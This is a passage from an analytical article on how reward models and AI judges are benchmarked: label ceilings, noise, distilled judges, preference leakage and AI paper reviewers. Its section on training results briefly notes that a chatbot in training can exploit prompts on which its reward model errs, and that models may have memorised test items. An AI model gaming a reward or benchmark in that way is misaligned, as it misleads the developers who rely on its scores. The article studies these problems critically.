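Malik and colleagues also kept the safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do. This makes the labels more dependable but the benchmark less informative about contested requests.

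According to *RightDiff* (2026), RM-Bench injects errors into answers and varies their style so that a model cannot do well by rewarding polish. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled by objective correctness.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts with different kinds of labels. The first consists of 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. Each pair of responses has one vote, and nobody checked whether other people would agree with it. The second uses 2,555 prompts from tests with known answers, and a model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

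The 2025 scores in the table are from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small reward models on up to 40 million comparisons. The 2026 scores are from *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026.

| Benchmark | Why one answer is preferred | Guessing | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
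| RewardBench | Mostly checked contrasts between good and bad answers | 50% | 97.8% (2025) |
| JudgeBench | It is correct | 50% | 96.4% (2026) |
| RM-Bench | It has no injected error | 50% | 96.0% (2025) |
| PPE, correctness | It is correct | 50% | 87.2% (2025) |
| RewardBench 2 | It passed a check for that topic | 25% | 86.5% (2025) |
| MT-Bench, without ties | People voted for it | 50% | 85.1% (2026) |
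| PPE, human votes | One person voted for it | 50% | 79.8% (2025) |

The comparison of reward models in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) has no scores higher than the table's on the benchmarks they share. But it leaves out the strongest Skywork model and the newest AI judges, so it does not show that progress has stopped.

A benchmark's top score can be low because the models make errors or because the labels limit how high any judge can score. The correct answers in PPE don't depend on people's opinions, so the 13 points missing from the top score there are mostly the models' errors. On the human votes, there are some of the missing 20 points that no judge could get.

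Filtering out disagreement can remove a large part of a dataset. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues found that at least two of them took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs. A benchmark that kept only the remaining pairs would have a much higher ceiling, but it couldn't measure how a reward model handles the disputed pairs.

Benchmarks from 2026 were designed to bring back some of these cases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks rely on general standards of quality and overlook preferences that vary by user. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that convey different preferences and tested whether reward models adjusted their choices. The best of 24 models picked the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Since the prompt indicates what the user wants, disagreement between people probably explains little of that shortfall.

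*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports and takes its labels from AI judges' scores. It keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, which makes the test harder but the labels more sensitive to small scoring errors. Three annotators with PhDs also ranked the reports and discussed their differences until they agreed, but as with grant panels, another group might have settled on a different order.

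The paper notes that only one of the 19 models tested had helped make the labels, in response to the concern that AI judges are being tested against AI-made labels. This rules out most direct overlap, but different AI judges can still share biases.

### How label errors shrink differences between judges

Label errors lower the scores of good judges and also bring them closer together. Suppose that a share e of the labels departs from the consensus at random, and that a judge gives the consensus verdict on a share a of the pairs. The judge matches the label when both follow the consensus or when both depart from it, so

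measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e of the labels depart from the consensus, a judge that always gives the consensus scores 1 − e, which is the label ceiling. The difference between any two judges' scores is their true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. When e is 25%, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 86% score 70% and 68%, so the measured gap is 2 points instead of 4.

With 2,000 comparisons, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 2 points. Testing both judges on the same pairs does not help much. If the judges make errors independently, they give different verdicts on about 21% of pairs, and the margin of error on the difference between their scores is also about 2 points. Researchers would therefore have only an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A 90% chance would require about 5,600 comparisons, compared with 1,400 if the labels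 were perfect.

Real label errors are spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose that 5% of the labels depart from the consensus on the clearer half of the comparisons and 45% on the more contested half, which keeps the average at 25%. The better judge's 4-point advantage would show up as 3.6 points if it came entirely from the clearer half, but as 0.4 points if it came entirely from the contested half. Detecting a 0.4-point difference would take well over 100,000 comparisons.

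A benchmark of single votes is therefore worst at detecting progress on difficult cases. Removing those cases makes the scores less noisy but does not solve this problem.

Errors in training labels matter less than errors in test labels, which directly change the score on the affected items. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising a quarter of the training labels lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4%. Some of the random labels would have been right by chance, and a model that learns from many examples averages out much of the remaining noise.

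This robustness also means that accuracy is a poor way to detect bad training data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on data in which some preferred and rejected answers had been swapped. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the pairs halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, but changed pairwise accuracy much less.

### Where scores on human votes levelled off

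Norman and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI judges are close to a limit in matching human votes, because they tested the same judges on several benchmarks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched 83.2% of the MT-Bench votes that picked a winner, and the best model from 2026 matched 85.1%. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and the best 2026 model scored 96.4%.

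Seven models from five companies scored between 84.1% and 85.1% on MT-Bench. One of them was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that scored only 66.4% on JudgeBench. Models have become much better at recognising correct answers, but this has therefore barely changed how often they agree with these voters.

The ceiling for first-turn MT-Bench votes without ties is between 81% and 89%, so the judges may have very little room to improve. Their scores could also have levelled off below the ceiling, for example because stronger judges lose points when they notice errors that the voters missed.

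Norman and colleagues also report kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, much lower than the accuracy figures, and attribute the whole difference to chance agreement. If the two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would explain only part of it, because an accuracy of 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which they exclude from accuracy but appear to include in kappa.

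Public prediction contests also suggest that Chatbot Arena votes are hard to predict. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, released more than 55,000 conversations with votes and offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting the votes on a hidden set. Entrants gave the probabilities that the first answer would win, that the second would win and that the two would tie. The score was the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and giving all three outcomes equal probability would score 1.10.

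Clist.by, a site that collects contest results, lists scores of 0.99 for the 79th-placed entry and 1.00 for the 119th. These are small improvements on guessing, but even perfect forecasts would not score zero. If voters on every comparison split 55% for one answer, 25% for the other and 20% for a tie, the best possible log loss would be about 1.00.

Some of the votes were certainly noise. In *Kaggle 4th Place Solution LMSYS Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, the team gave pairs of identical answers an 88% probability of a tie, based on the training data. This implies that about one voter in eight picked a winner between two copies of the same text.

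In a separate contest on Arena votes, where entrants only had to pick the winner, an accuracy of about 68.8% was enough for a place in the top 100, according to a participant's project page on ecosyste.ms. The best score on PPE's human votes in 2024 was 68.6%, from several AI judges combined. A ceiling could explain why different methods scored similarly, but entrants in public contests also copy each other's methods, and the AI judges may have shared weaknesses.

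### Explaining a score that looks too high

Nobody has measured the ceiling on Arena votes, because each pair in PPE has only one vote. Liu and colleagues report 79.8% for their best reward model, which would need a special explanation if the ceiling were about 70%. By the formula in the first section, a judge with no information about the voters can expect to reach 79.8% only if two voters would agree on at least 68% of the pairs. That is plausible, since people agree on 70% to 80% of pairs in many other datasets, although the Arena pairs come from 20 strong models and may be harder.

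A score above a plausible ceiling can have several causes. The simplest is that the ceiling was estimated from harder pairs than those in the benchmark. Researchers can check this by asking a second group of people to judge a sample of the benchmark's pairs. With 1,000 pairs, they could estimate the agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points and calculate the ceiling from it.

Another possibility is that the model saw the test items in training. This has happened before with reward benchmarks. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts (*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, 2026). Liu and colleagues collected the data for their newer models from more than 40 public sources, and PPE is also public. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility.

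Some of the Skywork results are consistent with leakage but don't prove it. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 77.3% on PPE's votes, while one of the same size based on Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 70.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' success to the quality of their training data, but both were trained on the same 26 million pairs, so data quality cannot explain the difference. The Llama model may have memorized more test items, or it may have been a better starting point. It also scored higher on the other benchmarks, including those based on correctness.

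Chatbot Arena votes cast after a model's training would help to settle whether it had memorised the old votes. If it had, it should score noticeably lower on the new ones. The new pairs may also be harder, so the test needs other reward models as a control. If their scores drop by the same amount, the pairs are the likely cause.

The third explanation is that the model has learned the voters' shared bias. New votes from the same website would not reveal this bias, because the new voters would probably share it. To detect it, researchers would need labels from a different group of qualified people, or pairs that separate the suspected bias from quality.

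RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer polished presentation to correctness. In its hardest condition, the wrong answer is the more polished one. An earlier Skywork model based on Gemma scored 88.9% in the easiest condition but only 42.1% in the hardest, which is worse than guessing. The Skywork model with the top score on Arena votes got 93.5% in the hardest condition. Unless it had seen those items too, a preference for polish is unlikely to explain its score on Arena votes.

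These causes can also occur together. PPE's voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, so a model has little chance to learn any individual's habits, but it can easily learn what Arena visitors tend to like as a group.

### Benchmark scores and the results of training

Developers want a reward model that helps to produce a good chatbot, and benchmark accuracy is only an indirect sign that it will. To test the connection, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers trained the chatbot to prefer the top-ranked answer to a lower-ranked one. They then put the nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on comparisons with versions without this training.

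Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted how well the trained chatbots did, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and their results. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those results. Four of the nine trained chatbots finished slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and categories, so the best ones probably did well partly by luck. The test votes and the final votes also both came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that had learned the voters' biases would have done well on both, whether or not the chatbot it trained was better in other ways. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final results for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while those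 with the correctness measures did not change.

A reward model's score in its weakest category often predicted the outcome better than its average score. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model makes mistakes. This would also explain why high overall accuracy is not enough.

Malik and colleagues found a stronger relationship when the reward model only had to select an answer. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests and used each of 113 reward models to choose one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The two tasks are similar because both involve picking a good answer from a fixed set.

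The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse chatbots because they were built on a different base model from the chatbot or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Once a reward model was moderately accurate, its match with the chatbot mattered more than its benchmark score.

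Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with three reward models. The models' average benchmark scores were 62.3%, 64.3% and 66.2%, and the chatbots trained with them scored 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8 on MT-Bench. The two rankings match, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

High RewardBench scores do not reliably predict results even on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80% to more than 90% did not consistently come with better results on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the ranking included fewer independent successes than it appeared to.

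### Rankings produced by AI judges

Other benchmarks use an AI judge to rank chatbots directly. In Arena-Hard Auto, a judge compares each chatbot's answers to 500 difficult Chatbot Arena questions with those of a fixed baseline model. A statistical model then converts the verdicts into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues argue in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) that such rankings can look precise but be largely noise. They had four AI judges rate answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. If the judges were following these criteria, the five ratings should have largely determined the verdict. But the ratings left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and up to 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. Most pairs of criteria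 also had correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between them. In the final ranking, however, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, which Feuer and colleagues take as evidence that converting verdicts into a ranking hides uncertainty.

The unexplained variance is not necessarily noise, because a judge that gave identical verdicts every time would produce the same result if it rewarded some quality outside the five criteria. Averaging over many questions removes noise, which also makes the near-perfect fit of the final ranking less suspicious. If only 10% of the variance in single verdicts came from stable differences between chatbots, the reliability of an average over 500 questions would still be 0.98 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

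The finding that judges' scores on different criteria move together is more worrying. If a judge marks an answer as more correct because it is better written, asking 500 questions will not remove the error. Feuer and colleagues studied only one benchmark and four judges, all now well behind the best models, and acknowledge that their results need to be repeated elsewhere.

Rerunning a judge measures noise more directly. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which also examines Arena-Hard, cites an experiment in which four judges repeated their work ten times with randomness set to a minimum. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close comparisons, and the main judge's overall ranking stayed the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used more randomness and found that 13.6% of verdicts flipped on average. The paper calls these outcomes incorrect, but a flip shows only that the judge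 was inconsistent, since either verdict could be right.

Changing the judge or its instructions can affect results more than rerunning the same judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models and found that more detailed instructions made judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient when marking answers right or wrong. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. The paper still concludes that AI judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Its tasks were simpler than ranking chatbots, so the figures may not apply to Arena-Hard. A change in leniency may also leave the ranking unchanged if the same judge scores every chatbot.

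Rankings are least dependable when models are close in quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that among ten leading models, differences between models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. With 80 questions, as in MT-Bench, this implies a reliability of only about 0.6 to 0.8 for a model's average score.

The same study estimated how large a score difference must be to be distinguishable from noise. On a scale from 0 to 5, the threshold ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, while the median reported improvement was 0.28 points. All 17 reported improvements it found for MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold. The paper attributes the problem to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, since the AI judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

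## Judges trained on a stronger model's verdicts

Running the strongest available model as a judge is expensive, and its owner may change it without notice. Developers therefore often train a smaller model, called a distilled judge or student, to imitate the verdicts of the stronger model, called the teacher. A student can match its teacher much more often than it matches people, so its accuracy means little unless readers know whether the reference labels came from the teacher or from people.

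### How developers make a distilled judge

For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers from 11 open models to 105,000 questions and instructions. For each question, they drew two answers at random, and GPT-4 scored both and explained the scores. They then trained 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot, to produce the same scores and explanations. They used 100,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. GPT-4's labels cost about $4,000, and the smallest trained model could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

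GPT-4's verdict sometimes depends on which answer comes first. Zhu and colleagues added copies of the training pairs with the answers and scores swapped to keep their student from learning this bias. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and discarded every pair on which its verdict changed with the order, which left 300,000 pairs. Their student also learned to write a reason for each verdict and a reference answer. A version trained on the verdicts alone matched people on 47% of test comparisons, compared with 59% for the full version, so the student apparently learned much from the explanations.

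In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) set out to build a judge that could apply any stated criterion. Their data cover 1,000 criteria and 20,000 instructions, with five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired the answers to make 200,000 comparisons, labelled each by which answer had the higher score, and had GPT-4 write an explanation for it. They then trained one copy of an open model to grade single answers and another to choose between two, and merged the copies' parameters into one judge.

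The teacher models in these projects are now well behind the best models. Two projects from 2026 took different approaches. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distilled a small judge from GPT-5.4 for one narrow question, whether a criticism of a research paper rests on correct premises, and used it to train an AI reviewer. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put examples of experts' verdicts in a large model's prompt instead of training a student.

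### JudgeLM's comparison with human agreement

The abstract of *JudgeLM* reports "an agreement exceeding 90% that even surpasses human-to-human agreement". The 90% is the largest student model's agreement with GPT-4. A footnote gives the human figure as 82%, the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench.

The exact figure is 90.06%, from a version of the student without the paper's corrections for answer order and prompt format. The finished judge matched GPT-4 on 89.03% of pairs, or 89.32% when it was also given a reference answer.

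A larger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. The 82% is how often two people agree, and people differ in taste and attention. The 90% is how often a student model reproduces a single teacher model's verdicts after training on 100,000 examples. A student could match a badly biased teacher on 99% of pairs. The two figures also come from different questions and answers. The human figure leaves out ties, while JudgeLM's counts a tie as a third verdict, which makes its task harder.

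Zhu and colleagues labelled the 5,000 test pairs themselves without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, then used their labels to check and refine GPT-4's. They do not report how often the two sets of labels differed, which would have shown how well GPT-4, the teacher model, matched people's judgements.

The Prometheus 2 results show how much the source of the labels matters. The first column of scores below is from a test set built the same way as the training data, and the second is from human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties.

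| Judge | Labels from a model | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2, based on Mistral 7B | 93.3% | 70.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, before training | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| Prometheus 2, based on Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 79.9% |

Both students beat GPT-4 on the model's labels but score about 8 to 9 points lower than it on the human labels. The smaller student also beats the larger one on the model's labels but not on the human labels. A high score on the model's labels therefore seems to reflect familiarity with how the dataset was built as well as good judgment. Training raised the larger student's score by nearly 7 points on the model's labels but by less than 1 point on MT-Bench. Its scores on two other sets of human labels rose by 6 and 8 points, so the training was still useful.

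### What agreement with a teacher implies

Suppose that a student matches its teacher on a share s of two-way choices, and the teacher matches people on a share t. The student then matches people whenever it follows the teacher on a comparison the teacher got right, or departs from the teacher on one the teacher got wrong. Its agreement with people must be between

s + t − 1 and 1 − |s − t|

For s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the range is 70% to 90%. The student scores 70% if it departs from the teacher only where the teacher was right, and 90% if it does so only where the teacher was wrong. If its departures are unrelated to the teacher's errors, its agreement with people is

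st + (1 − s)(1 − t) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%

The true figure will often be somewhat higher, because students tend to disagree with their teachers on close comparisons, where teachers also make more errors. Suppose half of the comparisons are clear and everyone agrees on them. On the other half, the student matches the teacher 80% of the time and the teacher matches people 60% of the time. Overall, s and t are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the student now matches people on 78% of comparisons.

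A student that matches its teacher on 90% of choices can agree with people at most 10 percentage points more often than the teacher does. It agrees with them more often only if people side with the student on more than half of the choices where the two differ.

For numerical scores, if the errors are unrelated, the student's correlation with people should equal its correlation with the teacher multiplied by the teacher's correlation with people. On one set of rated answers, the larger Prometheus 2 model correlated with GPT-4 at 0.659, and GPT-4 correlated with people at 0.679, which predicts a correlation of 0.45 between Prometheus 2 and people. The actual correlation was 0.555, so the student's scores reflected people's ratings more closely than this calculation predicts, but less closely than GPT-4's did.

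### When a student can beat its teacher

Training a judge on a stronger model's verdicts averages out the model's random errors, as it does with human verdicts, but the judge can still learn the systematic ones. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time on every kind of comparison and its errors are random, a judge trained on enough examples can learn to be right every time, even though it agrees with the stronger model only 80% of the time.

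Very high agreement with a teacher model suggests that few of the teacher's errors were random. JudgeLM predicted about 90% of GPT-4's verdicts, so at most about 10% were unpredictable, and averaging could not have corrected more than that.

JudgeLM is also the most striking example of a judge outperforming the model whose verdicts it was trained on. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the largest version of JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 66.5%. JudgeLM was also more consistent on its own test set, keeping the same verdict on 91% of pairs when the answers swapped positions, compared with 86% for GPT-4.

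The rule for ties probably explains part of JudgeLM's lead. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. This produced 330 ties in 999 comparisons, while people declared only 105. At least 225 of GPT-4's verdicts were therefore wrong, which capped its score at 77.5%. When it picked a winner, it matched people at least 84% of the time. The test set was also easier than most because the researchers had removed comparisons on which people strongly disagreed, cutting it from 2,500 to about 1,000.

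PandaLM's results suggest that the student's ability matters as well as the teacher's labels. The 7-billion-parameter version matched people on 59.3% of comparisons, below its teacher, GPT-3.5, at 63.0%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 66.9%, but its 3.9-point lead over the teacher is about the size of the margin of error. Even if the lead is real, the larger student may have relied on knowledge it had before this training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to averaging out the teacher's mistakes.

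Judges reported to match their teacher models do not always do so on new data. *Prometheus* (2023), which describes the predecessor of Prometheus 2, reports that its judge's scores correlated with people's about as well as GPT-4's did. When Kim and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version on another set of ratings, its correlation with people was 0.449, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4.

Students can also make errors that their teachers don't. After training on 3,500 examples without copies that swapped the answer order, the smallest JudgeLM model leaned towards the first answer on 19.8% of pairs and towards the second on 6.7%, compared with 6.1% and 8.1% for its teacher, GPT-4. With 100,000 training examples, the smallest student's imbalance fell from 13 points to 7, and the largest student's was under 2.

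### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined a systematic error that passes from one model to another through training data. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a chatbot too high because the judge is related to the model that wrote the chatbot's training data. The judge and that model may be the same or belong to the same family, or one may have been built from the other or trained on its outputs, as a distilled judge is trained on its teacher's.

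The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two open models on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the resulting chatbots against each other on two standard sets of questions.

Li and colleagues measured leakage by taking a chatbot's win rate when its own teacher judged, averaging that with its win rate when its opponent's teacher judged, and calculating the percentage by which the first rate exceeded the average. If a chatbot wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. They then averaged the scores of the two chatbots in each pair.

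| Teachers compared | Range of leakage scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% to 37.1% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% to 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% to 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large leakage score in this experiment involves Gemini. The results could mean mainly that Gemini's preferences differed from those of the other two. The scores near zero don't show that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased. If both favored the same style, each would favor the other's chatbot as much as its own, and the leakage score would stay near zero. The experiment also had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was closest to people's preferences.

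The bias increased with the share of training data that came from the related model. It was also greatest for the smallest chatbots, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because small models mostly learn features that recur often, such as formatting. Unlike these chatbots, a distilled judge learns from a model's verdicts rather than its answers. But if it has learned its teacher's formatting preferences, it would probably favour the same chatbots as the teacher.

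### AI judges that agree with each other but not with experts

The results in *LitReview Arena* show why checking a distilled judge against another company's AI judge is a weak test. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people experienced in writing AI papers to compare literature reviews, written by people and by AI systems, on topics they knew. The researchers then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons and measured its agreement with a second AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column below is the approximate label ceiling implied by the agreement between experts.

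| Quality judged | Two experts agree | Qwen matches experts | Two AI judges agree | Ceiling against one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83% | 59% | 78% | 83–91% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 55% | 75% | 56–67% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% | 75% | 64–76% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 62% | 74% | 56–67% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 61% | 75% | 86–92% |

The paper's text says experts agreed more than the AI judges did on structure and research suggestions, but its table shows the opposite. Experts agreed more only on literature coverage and overall usefulness, and even those differences are uncertain. The experts' figures are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that they come from only about 36 pairs of verdicts. The margin of error would then be 11 to 16 points.

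There is stronger evidence that the AI judges shared preferences with each other. If each judge matched the experts on 61% of comparisons of overall usefulness and their errors were independent, the judges would agree with each other only 52% of the time, but they agreed 75% of the time. Noise in the experts' labels can't explain this, because a judge that followed the experts' consensus would have matched one expert at least 86% of the time. On research suggestions, however, the experts agreed so little that Qwen's score of 62% may already be close to the ceiling. All of Qwen's scores are somewhat compressed towards 50%, because it received half credit whenever an expert did not pick a winner.

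Much of the disagreement was about reviews written by people. Experts preferred these to the AI reviews in 77% of comparisons with a winner, and ranked people first among the ten authors for overall usefulness, while Qwen ranked them eighth. Yet Qwen and the experts ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 based on the published ratings. Including people lowers the correlation to 0.64. The paper reports 0.467, perhaps because it used a different subset of expert verdicts. Qwen would therefore have been good at ranking AI systems but very poor at judging whether they had caught up with people.

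Adding relevant examples of experts' verdicts and suggestions from human-written reviews to Qwen's prompt raised the reported correlation from 0.467 to 0.792. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.634. Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.77 and 0.81 without examples, so Qwen's 0.467 should not be taken as typical of AI judges. Because there were only ten authors to rank, these correlations also depend heavily on where the judge places each one.

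### PaperCritic's labels

The PaperCritic project shows how much can be lost between people, a teacher model and a student model trained on the teacher's verdicts. Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to ICLR. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the criticisms and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then labelled each criticism for whether it was sound, meaning it rested on correct premises, and whether it raised a substantial doubt about one of the paper's main claims. A criticism that met both conditions counted as high-quality.

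To check these labels, three PhD students independently assessed 226 criticisms of seven papers. GPT-5.4's high-quality labels correlated with the students' at 0.624 on average, and the students' labels correlated with each other at 0.597. The ceiling for correlation with one person is √0.597, or 0.77, so GPT-5.4 reached about 81% of it.

The difference between 0.624 and 0.597 is much smaller than the margin of error, which is at least 0.08 and probably larger because many of the criticisms concern the same paper. The results support the paper's claim that the AI agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but they don't show that the AI does better.

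GPT-5.4 may also have favoured criticisms from its own model family. The published totals imply that it rated about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as high-quality but only 12% of the human reviewers'. This difference may instead be because GPT-5.2's criticisms were better. Comparing the PhD students' labels for the two sources would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only correlations for the two sources combined.

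Ryu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on GPT-5.4's soundness labels. The judge's correlation with GPT-5.4 rose from −0.06 to 0.41, but they report no comparison between the judge and people. GPT-5.4's soundness labels correlated with people's at 0.654, so if the judge's errors were otherwise unrelated to people's labels, its correlation with people would be only about 0.27.

Even this weak judge was useful for training. The researchers used it as one of the reward models for PaperCritic, their AI reviewer. They scored PaperCritic on how many of its criticisms were high-quality and how many known high-quality criticisms it found. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, it scored 45.1 when trained with the distilled judge and 19.7 when trained with the same model before distillation.

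GPT-5.4 graded these results, so part of the gain could reflect PaperCritic learning the grader's preferences. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded instead, PaperCritic scored 44.4 and kept its lead over the two strongest general models tested. This makes that explanation less likely, although GPT-5.4 had still selected the list of known high-quality criticisms. In a small human test, five of seven experts preferred PaperCritic's review to one from DeepSeek. If experts had no preference overall, at least five of seven would choose PaperCritic's review 23% of the time.

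### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Developers can correct an AI judge's bias with a small set of human labels. They average the AI's scores over many items, then adjust that average by the typical difference between the AI's scores and people's on items both have scored. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save.

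Correction matters most when the model under evaluation is better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they give the same answers. A model that gets those 80% right plus another 5% scores 95%. A better model that gets the same 80% right plus another 10% scores only 90%, because the judge marks every improvement on its own answers as a mistake.

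The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's scores and the human scores. Even with unlimited AI scores, the correction can make n human labels worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

The AI judge can therefore save at most a share ρ² of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as 2,000 human labels alone would.

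Accuracy alone doesn't show how useful a judge will be. Suppose a model gives good answers to 90 of 100 questions and the judge makes 10 errors. At best, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, so only half of its rejections are right. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and the judge saves at most 44% of the human labels. If it instead approves five bad answers and rejects five good ones, the maximum saving falls to 20%. A judge that approves every answer also makes 10 errors, but it saves no labels.

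The theorem has several conditions:

- Both the AI's score and the human score have two possible values, such as acceptable or unacceptable.
- The human labels count as the truth, and the researchers choose at random which items receive them.
- The correction must give the right average in expectation, without using a model of which prompts are difficult.
- The judge's scores match the human ones at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task.

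Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the standard correction method when judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The limit is looser for more accurate judges. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four, instead of two.

In their tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using a judge cut the number of human labels needed by less than half in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it evaluated. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exception was Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than its judges. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the reduction was also slightly more than half for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5% less accurate than the judge. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge, the reduction again stayed below half.

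The last condition often fails for chatbot comparisons, where a chatbot's score is its win rate. A chatbot may win only 55% of the time while the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. But noise in people's votes also limits how many human labels a judge can save. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the judge's agreement with people. In the first section's example, where the label ceiling is 75%, even a judge that always gave the consensus verdict would save only 25% of the human labels. Saving more than half would require agreement above 85%.

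Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible if judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. A distilled judge could meet the second condition only if its training labels are closer to people's verdicts than a general model's verdicts would be.

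## AI reviewers said to match human reviewers

Several groups have built AI systems that review research papers, and some report that their system matches human reviewers. How much this means depends on what the human reviewers had to do. NeurIPS committees often reached different decisions on the same papers, so an AI that predicts one committee's decisions as well as another committee does still makes many errors. But a reviewer who helped make a decision has an advantage in predicting it that no outside judge can have.

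### The Automated Reviewer

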